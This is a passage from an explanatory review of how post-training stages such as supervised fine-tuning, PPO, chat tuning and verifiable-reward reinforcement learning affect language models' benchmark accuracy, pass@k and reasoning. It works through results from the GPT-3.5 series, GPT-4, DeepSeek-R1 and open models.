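| Test | code-davinci-002 (base) | text-davinci-002 (FeedME) | text-davinci-003 (PPO) | gpt-3.5-turbo, March 2023 (chat) |
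|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 71.6% | 66.0% | 69.0% | 63.8% |
| GSM8K | 60.2% | 47.3% | 59.4% | 78.2% |
| MATH | 10.2% | 8.5% | 15.6% | 33.4% |
| HumanEval | 24.2% | 29.3% | 57.6% | 53.9% |

FeedME lowered scores on all three tests that depend on written reasoning (GSM8K, MATH and BIG-Bench Hard). The largest drop was on GSM8K, where the tuned model solved about a fifth fewer problems than the base model. PPO then reversed nearly all of that drop and about half of the drop on BIG-Bench Hard, and it raised the MATH score above the base model's. It also nearly doubled the HumanEval score, although the base model slightly outperformed the tuned models when each had 100 attempts per problem.

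Chat tuning more than doubled the MATH score and raised the GSM8K score by 19 points, but the BIG-Bench Hard score fell to its lowest level in the series. Extra training on mathematics problems would explain this pattern better than a general improvement in reasoning, which should have raised the BIG-Bench Hard score too. However, Ye and colleagues could not determine from OpenAI's documentation which tasks the company had used for fine-tuning.

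Zheng and colleagues' main results include 23 tests of accuracy, from trivia to programming. This table counts the scores that rose and fell at each step, however small the change:

| Step | Rose | Fell | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci to text-davinci-001 (FeedME) | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| code-davinci-002 to text-davinci-002 (FeedME) | 6 | 17 | 0 |
| text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 (PPO) | 20 | 3 | 0 |
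| text-davinci-003 to gpt-3.5-turbo, March 2023 (chat) | 16 | 7 | 0 |

Zheng and colleagues fairly describe text-davinci-003 as comparable to the base model or slightly worse on most tests other than programming. Most of the losses in this series came with FeedME, and PPO made up for many of them, so the description could wrongly suggest that reinforcement learning caused the losses.

This is the reverse of the InstructGPT result, where PPO lowered several scores well below those of the SFT model. OpenAI may have used the pre-training mixture for text-davinci-003, which would have prevented some of the decline. The tests and the models from which PPO started also differ. The two sets of results do not support a general rule that PPO raises or lowers accuracy.

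### Does fine-tuning help weak base models more?

FeedME raised most of davinci's scores but lowered most of code-davinci-002's. Zheng and colleagues conclude from this that SFT helps weaker base models more, and that stronger ones gain little or lose accuracy. They point to a similar pattern in Meta's models, where fine-tuning raised LLaMA-65B's MMLU score but improved the stronger Llama 2 70B only marginally.

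There is little evidence that FeedME, a form of supervised fine-tuning, improves reasoning. After FeedME, davinci's score fell from 39.1% to 38.6% on BIG-Bench Hard and rose from 12.1% to 15.6% on GSM8K. Neither version solved any MATH problems. Most of the large gains were on tests of knowledge and reading.

Fine-tuning doesn't always help a weak base model, either. Davinci-instruct-beta, an earlier instruction-tuned version of davinci, beat davinci on 11 of the 23 tests and did worse on another 11. On one set of factual questions, it scored 11.1% and davinci scored 37.3%. So the choice of training examples must matter, as well as the strength of the base model.

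The scoring method may explain much of the rest. HellaSwag questions have four options, so random guessing gets about 25%. Zheng and colleagues had the models write their answers. With one example in the prompt, davinci scored 22.8%, and FeedME raised this to 34.6%. Ouyang and colleagues checked which ending the model assigned the highest probability. The GPT-3 model of the same size as davinci scored 79.1%, and SFT lowered this to 74.1%. OpenAI used different training data for the two tuned models, but davinci's low starting score left far more room for improvement.

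The gap on DROP is similar. Davinci scored 2.5 in Zheng and colleagues' test, while GPT-3 scored 35.3 in OpenAI's. OpenAI cut off each answer at the first line break, which removes any text a base model adds after answering. Extra words lower an F1 score, so the cutoff probably raised GPT-3's score a good deal.

The exceptions in the GPT-3.5 series fit this explanation. Code-davinci-002 is a strong base model, yet it scored only 10.7 on DROP, and FeedME raised that to 47.7. FeedME also raised the score on MGSM, a set of GSM8K problems in ten other languages, from 7.9% to 22.9%, but lowered the score on the English problems by 13 points. A model that had become better at arithmetic should have improved on both.

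The effect of tuning on accuracy may therefore depend less on how strong the base model is than on how well it handles the test's format. A strong base model that picks up the format from an example has less to gain from tuning, and any loss in accuracy is easier to see.

### Results on nine language tasks

Ye and colleagues compared the same models on 21 datasets covering nine tasks, such as finding names in a text or deciding whether a review is favourable. They concluded that FeedME improved code-davinci-002's results on two of the tasks, matching sentences by meaning and working out what a pronoun refers to. On the others, the tuned model did about as well as the base model or worse, especially with examples in the prompt. PPO made little difference on most tasks and lowered results on sentence matching and judging reviews.

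These comparisons are less precise than the dataset sizes suggest, because the researchers tested some models on only a sample of the questions. They tested the two base models on 100 questions per dataset, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 on up to 1,000, and the other two models on the full datasets. If a model scores 70% on 100 random questions, its true accuracy could easily be 9 points higher or lower. With 1,000 questions, the margin is about 3 points. The researchers also report how much scores varied between three wordings of the prompt, but that doesn't measure the error from using a small sample.

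Some gaps are unlikely to come from sampling alone. On laptop reviews, with three examples in the prompt, the base model correctly classified opinions about particular features 97% of the time. The FeedME model scored 85%, the PPO model 86% and the chat model 91%. The base model was tested on only 100 of the 331 reviews, and its lead would be inflated if those were easier than the rest, but a random sample would rarely produce a gap as large as its 11-point lead over the PPO model.

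Other results are harder to trust because they depend on the prompt. On CoNLL 2003, a collection of sentences in which the model must find and classify names, the base model code-davinci-002 scored 69.0 with no examples in the prompt and 54.5 with three. Text-davinci-002 improved from 54.7 to 61.6. The base model therefore leads by 14 points with no examples but trails by 7 with three.

On SQuAD 1.1, an earlier version of the reading test, scores fell at every training stage when the prompt included no examples. The table shows how often an answer matched the correct one exactly, and the F1 score, which also gives credit for partial matches.

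| SQuAD 1.1 | Base | FeedME | PPO | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, no examples | 78.3 | 65.3 | 43.4 | 26.8 |
| F1, no examples | 84.1 | 78.5 | 67.2 | 54.9 |
| F1, three examples | 86.7 | 82.8 | 89.6 | 80.1 |

The steady fall in the first row may reflect longer answers rather than worse reading. Ye and colleagues point out that the chat model tends to answer in full sentences. If the correct answer is "Denver" and the model writes "The game took place in Denver", it gets no credit for an exact match. Giving it three examples shortened its answers and raised its F1 score by 25 points. With three examples, the PPO model scored highest.

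Ye and colleagues also report that, with three examples, the base model led the others by ten to twenty points. On SQuAD 1.1 this lead seems to come from a copying error, since the base model's exact-match scores are identical to its F1 scores. On SQuAD 2.0 the base model does lead, with an exact-match score of 85.3 against 76.3 for the PPO model, though the base model was again tested on only 100 questions.

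Answering with a label that the test doesn't allow can also lower a model's score. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?*, gave text-davinci-003 film reviews to classify as positive or negative. The model often answered "neutral", which always counted as wrong. This may partly explain why PPO seemed to make the model worse at judging reviews. A "neutral" answer is a real failure for someone who needs one of the two labels, but it doesn't mean that the model misunderstood the review.

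### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

OpenAI tested GPT-4 before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice sections of 28 exams, including school-leaving exams, the entrance test for US law schools and tests for sommeliers. It reports that the base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%, and concludes that RLHF did not substantially change what the model could do.

Scores on single exams moved much more. The model after RLHF did better on 13 exams and worse on 15. Since OpenAI also lists the number of questions in each exam, one can work out how many answers lie behind a change:

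| Exam | Questions | Correct, base model | Correct, after RLHF | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 27 | 23 | 90.0% to 76.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 35 | 43 | 58.3% to 71.7% |
| AP Calculus BC | 45 | 30 | 26 | 66.7% to 57.8% |
| GRE Quantitative | 40 | 23 | 27 | 57.5% to 67.5% |
| AMC 10 | 25 | 7 | 6 | 28.0% to 24.0% |
| AMC 12 | 25 | 5 | 8 | 20.0% to 32.0% |

(AP exams test university-level subjects in US high schools, the GRE is for graduate school applicants, and the AMC exams are high-school mathematics competitions.)

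The drop of 13 points in microeconomics comes from four questions, and the change on the AMC 10 from one. To judge whether such changes mean anything, suppose that two models are equally good and each gets a share p of n questions right. If their results were independent, the difference between their scores would typically be about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error of the difference is about 10 points for the microeconomics exam and 9 for the chemistry exam, and scores changed by 13 points on each. Chance alone would produce differences this large, relative to the standard error, on about four of 28 exams. The true standard error may be somewhat smaller, because the two models answered the same questions and probably missed many of the same ones. Even so, these exams are weak evidence that RLHF made GPT-4 worse at economics or better at chemistry.

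Across all 28 exams, the base model answered about 2,604 of 3,338 questions correctly and the model after RLHF about 2,597, which is 78% for both. On the six mathematics and statistics exams, each model answered 142 of 233 questions correctly. After RLHF, the number of correct answers fell by about 34 on the largest exam, a set of 1,080 medical questions, and rose by about 23 across the three wine exams.

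The microeconomics result may also reflect missing images. In text-only runs, OpenAI replaced each image with a meaningless file name. On the statistics exam, a common wrong response was that the question could not be answered without the graph. Elsewhere in the same report, the model after RLHF matches the base model's 90.0% on the microeconomics exam, apparently because that run included the images. RLHF may have made the model less willing to guess when a graph was missing, although OpenAI did not test this.

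The exam prompt helped the base model by making the task look like a document to continue. It began with the heading "ANSWER KEY" and a line announcing the answers to an exam, followed by five solved problems, each with a question, options, an explanation and the correct letter. The new question came next, then the words that introduce an explanation, so a base model that continues the text will write one. In OpenAI's sample prompt, the testing program then adds "The answer is therefore" and an opening bracket, so the model only has to fill in the letter.

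With this prompt, the base model had little need to recognise an instruction or choose a format, so the comparison leaves out much of what post-training teaches. OpenAI did not repeat the comparison on essays and other free-response questions, because its method there probably favoured a model that follows instructions. The exam results therefore support only the conclusion that RLHF did not noticeably change how often GPT-4 picked the right option when the prompt made the task clear.

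RLHF greatly improved GPT-4's performance on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model chooses true answers over appealing popular misconceptions. Before RLHF, the GPT-4 base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5.

### Changes between versions of the same chat model

Dated versions of one chat model sometimes differ in score as much as models from different training stages do. Some abilities improve between versions while others get worse, which Zheng and colleagues call a "seesaw phenomenon". Between March and June 2023, gpt-3.5-turbo rose from 82.3% to 98.0% on MBPP, a test of short Python programs. Its MATH score fell, but the size of the drop is uncertain because the figures are 32.0% to 15.0% in the paper's text and 33.4% to 20.4% in its table.

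The measured effect of chat tuning is much smaller with the June version of gpt-3.5-turbo than with the March version. Compared with text-davinci-003, the March version scored 5 points lower on BIG-Bench Hard and 18 points higher on MATH. The June version scored only 1 point lower on BIG-Bench Hard and 5 points higher on MATH.

GPT-4 also changed between March and June. Its MGSM score fell from 82.2% to 68.7%, while its GSM8K score stayed at 92.1%. MGSM's problems are translated from GSM8K, so the model had probably not become worse at the arithmetic. It may have had more trouble with some of the languages, or started writing its answers in a form that the scoring program missed.

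The November 2023 version of gpt-3.5-turbo scored 35.2% on BIG-Bench Hard, roughly half the June version's score and lower than the 39.1% of davinci, the GPT-3 base model. But it solved 73.8% of the GSM8K problems, against davinci's 12.1%, so its general reasoning had probably not fallen below davinci's. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring program could miss some answers.

Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou drew wide attention to such changes in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). In the first version of the paper, they asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime and told it to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in the March version to 2.4% in the June version, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

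Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, replied in *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?* (2023) that all 500 numbers were prime. A model could therefore score 100% by always answering "prime", or zero by always answering "not prime", without checking any of the numbers. When Narayanan and Kapoor tested GPT-4 on numbers that were not prime, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime". They concluded that the model's behaviour had changed but its ability had not.

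Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added 500 numbers that were not prime. GPT-4's accuracy on the combined set was 84% in March and 51% in June. The June result is what guessing would give, but the March version seems to have done more than guess. The researchers attribute part of the drop to the June version being less likely to write out its steps when told to. This is still a change in behaviour, since a model can stop following an instruction to show its work and still be able to do the work. Either way, users get fewer correct answers from the same prompt.

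### A comparison from 2025

Newer training methods can raise accuracy far more than any stage of the GPT-3.5 series did. *DeepSeek-R1*, a 2025 paper in *Nature*, reports scores for each training stage of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The base model solved 15.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, a difficult US mathematics competition. After reinforcement learning with no SFT, it solved 77.9%. The rewards in that stage came mostly from automatic checks of the answers rather than from human preferences.

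The model trained by reinforcement learning alone produced reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on several thousand examples of long, readable reasoning. This version followed instructions better but scored only 59.0% on AIME. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 74.0%, and further fine-tuning and reinforcement learning brought the finished model to 79.8%.

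Reinforcement learning raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy after SFT, as it had in the GPT-3.5 series. But SFT also made DeepSeek's strong base model much better at mathematics, whereas FeedME had made code-davinci-002 worse. DeepSeek's examples were full of worked reasoning, while OpenAI's InstructGPT demonstrations were typically a sentence or two long. Accuracy probably depends more on the content of the examples and what the rewards measured than on whether a stage uses SFT or reinforcement learning.

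## Does the training add reasoning ability, or make the first answer more reliable?

The training mostly makes the first answer more reliable. In the GPT-3.5 series, FeedME and PPO together more than doubled the share of programming problems the model solved on its first attempt, but the base model solved slightly more than the trained model when each had 100 attempts per problem. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers often has the same effect on small open models. In some experiments, however, a model could solve certain problems only after training. Researchers disagree about how much ability this adds, and about whether counting successes over many attempts is a fair way to measure it.

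### How pass@k works

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. Drawing just k answers and looking for a correct one would give a result that depends heavily on luck. Researchers instead draw a larger number of answers, n, count the correct ones, c, and work out how often a random choice of k answers would include a correct one:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

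The fraction is the share of possible sets of k answers in which every answer is wrong. Suppose a model gives 10 answers and 2 are correct. For k = 1, the formula gives 1 − 8/10, or 0.20. For k = 5, there are 252 possible sets, and 56 of them contain only wrong answers, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. A simpler method treats 20% as the model's true success rate and calculates 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67, but it underestimates pass@k on average. A model's score on a benchmark is its average pass@k over all the problems.

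If a model's true chance of solving a problem in one attempt is p, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A problem that it solves once in 100 attempts adds almost nothing to its average pass@1 but has a pass@256 of 92%. Pass@1 and pass@k for large k can therefore move in opposite directions. For example, a base model that solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time has an average pass@1 of 16% and an average pass@100 of 93%. If training raises the first success rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, average pass@1 rises to 45% and average pass@100 falls to 50%.

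### Repeated attempts by the GPT-3.5 models

Zheng and colleagues measured pass@k on two sets of Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP. They tested every model at the same sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is.

| Test | Attempts | code-davinci-002 (base) | text-davinci-002 (FeedME) | text-davinci-003 (PPO) | gpt-3.5-turbo, March 2023 (chat) | GPT-4, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
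| HumanEval | 1 | 24.2% | 29.3% | 57.6% | 53.9% | 66.3% |
| HumanEval | 10 | 68.9% | 71.9% | 81.3% | 72.2% | 79.6% |
| HumanEval | 100 | 91.5% | 89.0% | 89.6% | 78.7% | 82.9% |
| MBPP | 1 | 67.3% | 70.2% | 77.0% | 82.3% | 85.5% |
| MBPP | 80 | 97.5% | 95.7% | 96.1% | 95.3% | 95.3% |

The PPO model's large lead over the base model on HumanEval shrank to 12 points when each model had ten attempts per problem, and with 100 attempts the base model was slightly ahead. Zheng and colleagues treat success within 100 attempts (pass@100) as a measure of a model's underlying ability to solve a problem, and success on a single attempt (pass@1) as a measure of how reliably it writes a working program. They interpret the results as showing that tuning made the model more likely to solve on the first try problems it had previously solved only occasionally, but slightly reduced its underlying ability.

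The gain on the first try is too large to be chance, but the loss over 100 attempts may not be real. Given 100 attempts at each of HumanEval's 164 problems, the base model solved about 150, the FeedME model 146 and the PPO model 147. Two equally good models could easily differ by that much. The base model left only about 14 problems unsolved, so HumanEval had little room to show any new ability, and MBPP had even less. Both tests consist of short programs, so they can't show how these models would have done with repeated attempts in mathematics or on BIG-Bench Hard.

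GPT-4's results cast doubt on pass@100 as a measure of ability. GPT-4 solved far more problems than the base model, code-davinci-002, on the first attempt and beat it on almost every other test, yet it scored almost 9 points lower with 100 attempts. This is probably because tuned models' answers vary less, so extra attempts help less, rather than because GPT-4 is worse at programming. Going from one attempt to 100 added 67 points to the base model's score and 17 to GPT-4's. Zheng and colleagues found that a higher temperature lowers pass@1 on programming tests but raises pass@100, so more random sampling might have narrowed the gap.

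The chat model, gpt-3.5-turbo, had the lowest pass@100 of all the models. Zheng and colleagues group it with smaller models. If it really was smaller than text-davinci-003, chat tuning may explain little of the drop between the two.

The practical value of a high pass@100 depends on whether there is a way to pick out a correct answer from the 100. A programmer with a set of tests can run 100 programs and keep one that works. Someone who asks a chatbot a question usually gets one answer, so they benefit only from the rise in pass@1.

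### Training on verifiable rewards

Verifiable rewards replace the reward model of RLHF with a program that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For mathematics the program usually compares the final answer with a known solution, and for programming it runs tests. For the earlier problem about the price of 12 pencils, "8 dollars" earns 1 and "24 dollars" earns 0, however convincing the explanation. Training tries to maximise the average reward:

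$$J(\theta) = E_{x\sim D}\Big[E_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[V(x,y)\big]\Big]$$

Here x is a problem from the training set D, y is an answer sampled from the model π with parameters θ, and V is the checking program. The average reward equals the average pass@1 on the training problems, so this training directly rewards success on a single attempt.

PPO can use these rewards, but many researchers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method behind DeepSeek-R1. GRPO needs no value function. It samples a group of answers to the same problem and compares each answer's reward, r_i, with the group's average:

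$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here r̄ is the average reward and σ_r is the standard deviation of the rewards. A_i is called the advantage, and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If two of eight answers are correct, the correct ones get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58.

If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and all the advantages are zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues argue in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) that this is why standard training has trouble extending what a model can solve. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, all eight answers will be wrong about 99% of the time.

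OpenAI has trained its reasoning models with large-scale reinforcement learning since o1, introduced in 2024. Its *Learning to reason with LLMs* reports that reinforcement learning taught o1 to use its chain of thought productively, and that the model kept improving with more of this training and more time to think. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that OpenAI has published little about how the training worked, so outsiders can't tell how much of the reward came from automatic checks. Researchers have mostly used open models to compare models before and after this kind of training, since anyone can download and sample their base versions.

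### Base models that catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared open base models with versions trained on verifiable rewards. Their mathematics models came from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and had between 7 and 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128. Tests of programming and of mathematics with images gave similar results.

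In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. The base model could also solve almost every AIME 2024 problem that its trained version solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training made the model more likely to sample solutions it could already produce, but added no new ones and lost some.

They also asked whether the base model could have written the trained model's answers. To find out, they measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probabilities to the tokens of a text:

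$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1\, p_2 \cdots p_T}\right)^{1/T}$$

Here T is the number of tokens, and p₁ to p_T are the probabilities the model gives them, each based on the problem and the tokens before it. The trained model's answers had low perplexity under the base model, similar to the perplexity of the answers the base model was most likely to write. But this test covered only two problems, with 16 answers from each model. Perplexity is also an average over all T tokens, so it can stay low even when an answer contains a rare but decisive step. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, one token with a probability of 0.001 raises the perplexity by less than 1%.

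The main result held up better when the researchers changed the set-up. Raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's did not close the gap. Sampling 32 answers per training problem instead of eight helped only slightly, and six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results.

Researchers have also improved a base model's answers without training it. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) cites work that sampled from a sharpened version of the model's distribution, in which probable answers become even more probable. This method matched or outperformed reinforcement learning, which suggests that the training had taught the model little that was new.

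Some of the gain in pass@1 may come from better instruction following rather than better reasoning. Yue and colleagues gave the base models no worked examples, and many of the models' answers were badly formatted or made no sense. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) accepted a correct answer anywhere in a response as long as the model had put it in a box, the usual way to mark a final answer in mathematics. This raised the base model's scores on every test. They attribute part of the benefit of short training runs to better instruction following, much as with the earlier GPT models.

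Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, looked for changes inside a one-billion-parameter model. They planted arithmetic errors in its solutions to GSM8K problems and trained simple classifiers to detect the errors from the network's internal activity. The classifiers did about equally well at all 13 checkpoints, so the model's internal signs of an error had not become clearer, but the same method did find a change at the final answer. However, first-attempt accuracy rose only from 58.0% to 61.3% over this period, and a training run that raised it more might have changed more inside the model.

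Their pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, whereas it had fallen in Yue and colleagues' experiments. The rise amounts to three problems out of 128.

### Lucky guesses

With enough attempts, a model will sometimes reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 12% chance of hitting the right one in 128 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024. Programming tests are much harder to pass by luck, and Yue and colleagues found the same pattern there, so guessing can't explain all of their results.

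They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model had found at least one valid solution to 24 of the 25 problems they checked, and the trained model to 23. On AIME 2024, after they set aside an unclear case, the base model had valid solutions to five of six problems, and the trained model to four. The samples are small, but they suggest that most of the base model's correct answers came from valid reasoning.

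Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, came to a different conclusion by giving credit only when the answer and the reasoning were both correct. Another language model judged each solution several times. With ordinary pass@k, the 32-billion-parameter base model again caught up with its trained version. With the stricter measure, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, even at 1,024 attempts. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which came out after the base model's training data was collected, so the base model could not have memorised the solutions.

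Other tests showed less benefit. On two easier sets of problems, the base model reasoned correctly within a few attempts. On Minerva, training brought no improvement, perhaps because Minerva includes physics and answers in many forms, while the training problems were all mathematics with whole-number answers. The result also depends on a judge that makes mistakes, although the researchers checked some of its hardest decisions by hand.

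Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding only the final answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose valid reasoning leads to a correct answer with probability α, flawed reasoning does so with a lower probability β, and a share p_c of the model's attempts are valid. With a large group of answers, the average advantages under GRPO are

$$E[A\mid\text{valid}] = \frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad E[A\mid\text{flawed}] = \frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

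where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α is 0.9, β is 0.1 and a fifth of the attempts are valid, valid reasoning gets an average advantage of 1.46 and flawed reasoning −0.36. Training therefore favours valid reasoning even though the checker sees only the answer. But if no attempt contains valid reasoning, there is nothing to favour. The argument is compatible with Yue and colleagues' view that training makes existing solutions more common.

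Training also favours valid reasoning only weakly on problems where flawed reasoning often reaches the correct answer. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training, the model learned to answer most of the easier training problems correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those correct answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

### Problems gained and lost in training

A model's pass@256 can fall even as it starts to solve new problems, because the score combines gains and losses. Chen and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on the MATH problems and tracked the test problems that its base version had failed in all 256 attempts. The trained model solved some of these early in training, but it failed in all 256 attempts at a larger number of problems that the base version had solved.

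Chance will produce some of these changes. A problem that a model solves once in 500 attempts has a 60% chance of showing no success in 256, so it can look impossible before training and solvable afterwards without any real improvement. The researchers' second experiment is more convincing. They updated the model only on problems it had just failed in all eight attempts, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult tests. The model could learn from complete failure because the researchers gave wrong answers a reward of −1 and did not use GRPO's comparison with the group, so it became less likely to repeat those answers.

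Training on problems the model could already solve had the opposite effect. Raising a success rate from 0.1% to 0.2% increases pass@256 from 23% to 40%. Raising it from 12.5% to 90% hardly changes pass@256, which is already almost 100%, but still makes the model's answers more alike. Most updates in standard training are of this second kind. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training data, average pass@1 on the two difficult tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

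Chen and colleagues then designed a method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), that gives most weight to problems the model rarely solves and skips those it solves often. The table compares it with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Test | Pass@1, base | Pass@1, BBG | Pass@256, base | Pass@256, REINFORCE | Pass@256, BBG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5% | 75.6% | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
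| OlympiadBench | 28.5% | 37.1% | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| Minerva | 24.4% | 37.1% | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4% | 9.9% | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

BBG made the first answer more reliable without the usual drop in pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts. The result is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning can add new abilities, because pass@256 stayed almost level with the base model's on three of the four tests. On the fourth, AIME 2025, it rose by 10 points, which is three problems out of 30.

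The losses matter most to people who run a model many times and check the results. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that extra attempts add little where the model's most likely answer is already correct. They help most on problems the model solves only occasionally, which are the ones it tends to stop solving after training. Training can therefore improve a model's single answers but worsen the results when a system searches through many of its solutions.

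### Longer training and help from a stronger model

Other researchers have found that reinforcement learning can also raise pass@k at large k. Wen and colleagues cite one project that reported gains at k up to 1,024, and another that found new patterns of reasoning after prolonged training. The second project's researchers suggested that earlier experiments had covered only one subject, such as mathematics, and had stopped before the model had explored much. Some apparent counterexamples come from tests with too few attempts per problem. In *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), three trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters stayed well ahead of their base versions, but the tests stopped at 16 attempts, and Yue and colleagues' base models often needed many more than that to catch up.

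Training on worked solutions from a stronger model has a clearer effect. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning written by R1, a process called distillation. The distilled model beat its base model at every value of k. So SFT extended what this model could solve, whereas reinforcement learning on the same base model did not.

Cai and colleagues combined the two methods. They sampled 256 answers per problem to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then used reinforcement learning on a wider set. After three rounds, pass@256 averaged 9.8 points above the base models' across five models and three mathematics tests, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The gain from the combined method suggests that very few examples may be enough to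 give reinforcement learning correct solutions to reward. Because the method includes a teacher, its success doesn't show that a model can discover new kinds of solution through rewards alone.

The examples can also do harm. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), describes a trade-off for models that will later go through reinforcement learning. If a model imitates the examples too closely, its answers can vary so little that it has trouble exploring other solutions in that later stage.

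### What the latest GPT models have solved

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a benchmark of advanced mathematics, and that it helped solve long-standing open problems. These results show that models trained this way can do more than repeat solutions from their training data, since an open problem has no known solution to memorise. The 7- to 32-billion-parameter models in the dispute could not come close to these results.

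They don't show which part of the training was responsible. GPT-6 Astra's pre-training was also new, and a better base model would raise the limit that Yue and colleagues describe. To separate the effect of pre-training from that of later training, someone would have to give GPT-6 Astra's base model the same problems many times, and OpenAI doesn't offer that model to customers.

For long problems, the difference between adding ability and improving reliability also becomes less clear. If a base model gets each step of a 50-step proof right 80% of the time, it would complete the proof about once in 70,000 attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. Training that raised the success rate for each step to 98% would only make the model more reliable at steps it could already do, but the model would then complete the proof 36% of the time.

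A model could not easily learn this from the 50-step proof itself, because it would almost never earn a reward. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* proves more generally that when rewards depend only on the final outcome, improving much on the base model can, in the worst case, take exponentially many checked answers. Training on shorter problems is one way to avoid this difficulty. The same base model would complete a ten-step proof about 11% of the time, so most groups of eight attempts would include a success, and the greater reliability might then carry over to longer proofs.

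*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can teach a model the intended strategy for the problems it trains on, but that the model may still fall back on a more fragile strategy when problems are harder and less familiar.

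## Do tuned models make more or fewer human-like reasoning errors?

Whether tuned models make more human-like errors depends on the kind of error and the stage of training. On trick problems that have a right answer, models tuned with FeedME and PPO gave the tempting wrong answer more often than people did, but later chat models mostly avoided it. When models chose between products or gambles, fine-tuning usually made their choices shift in the same ways as people's, and GPT-4 still showed such shifts. Newer models also answer familiar-looking riddles as if they contained a trick even when it has been removed, an error people make less often.

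### Problems with a tempting wrong answer

The cognitive reflection test consists of short problems that look easier than they are. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the test taker has to work out the price of the ball. Many people answer 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

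Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, used 150 new problems of this kind, 50 of each of three types:

- **Price:** A potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The camera seems to cost 40 cents but costs 20.
- **Rate:** Seven people take 7 hours to tailor 7 jackets. Four people seem to need 4 hours to tailor 4 jackets, but they also need 7.
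- **Doubling:** A colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days. The cave seems to be half full after 30 days, but this happens on day 59.

The researchers added 50 questions of a kind psychologists call semantic illusions, each containing a false assumption. One asks where on their bodies whales have their gills, and a correct answer points out that whales have none. When a model's answer accepted the assumption, the researchers asked it separately whether whales have gills. They counted the first answer as a case of the illusion only if the model answered the second question correctly.

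Ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to GPT-4, answered all 200 questions, and 455 people answered four each. In the table, an "intuitive" answer is the tempting wrong one.

| | Reflection problems: correct | Intuitive | Other wrong | Illusions: correct | Intuitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 1% | 5% | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| text-davinci-001 (FeedME) | 3% | 70% | 27% | 6% | 80% |
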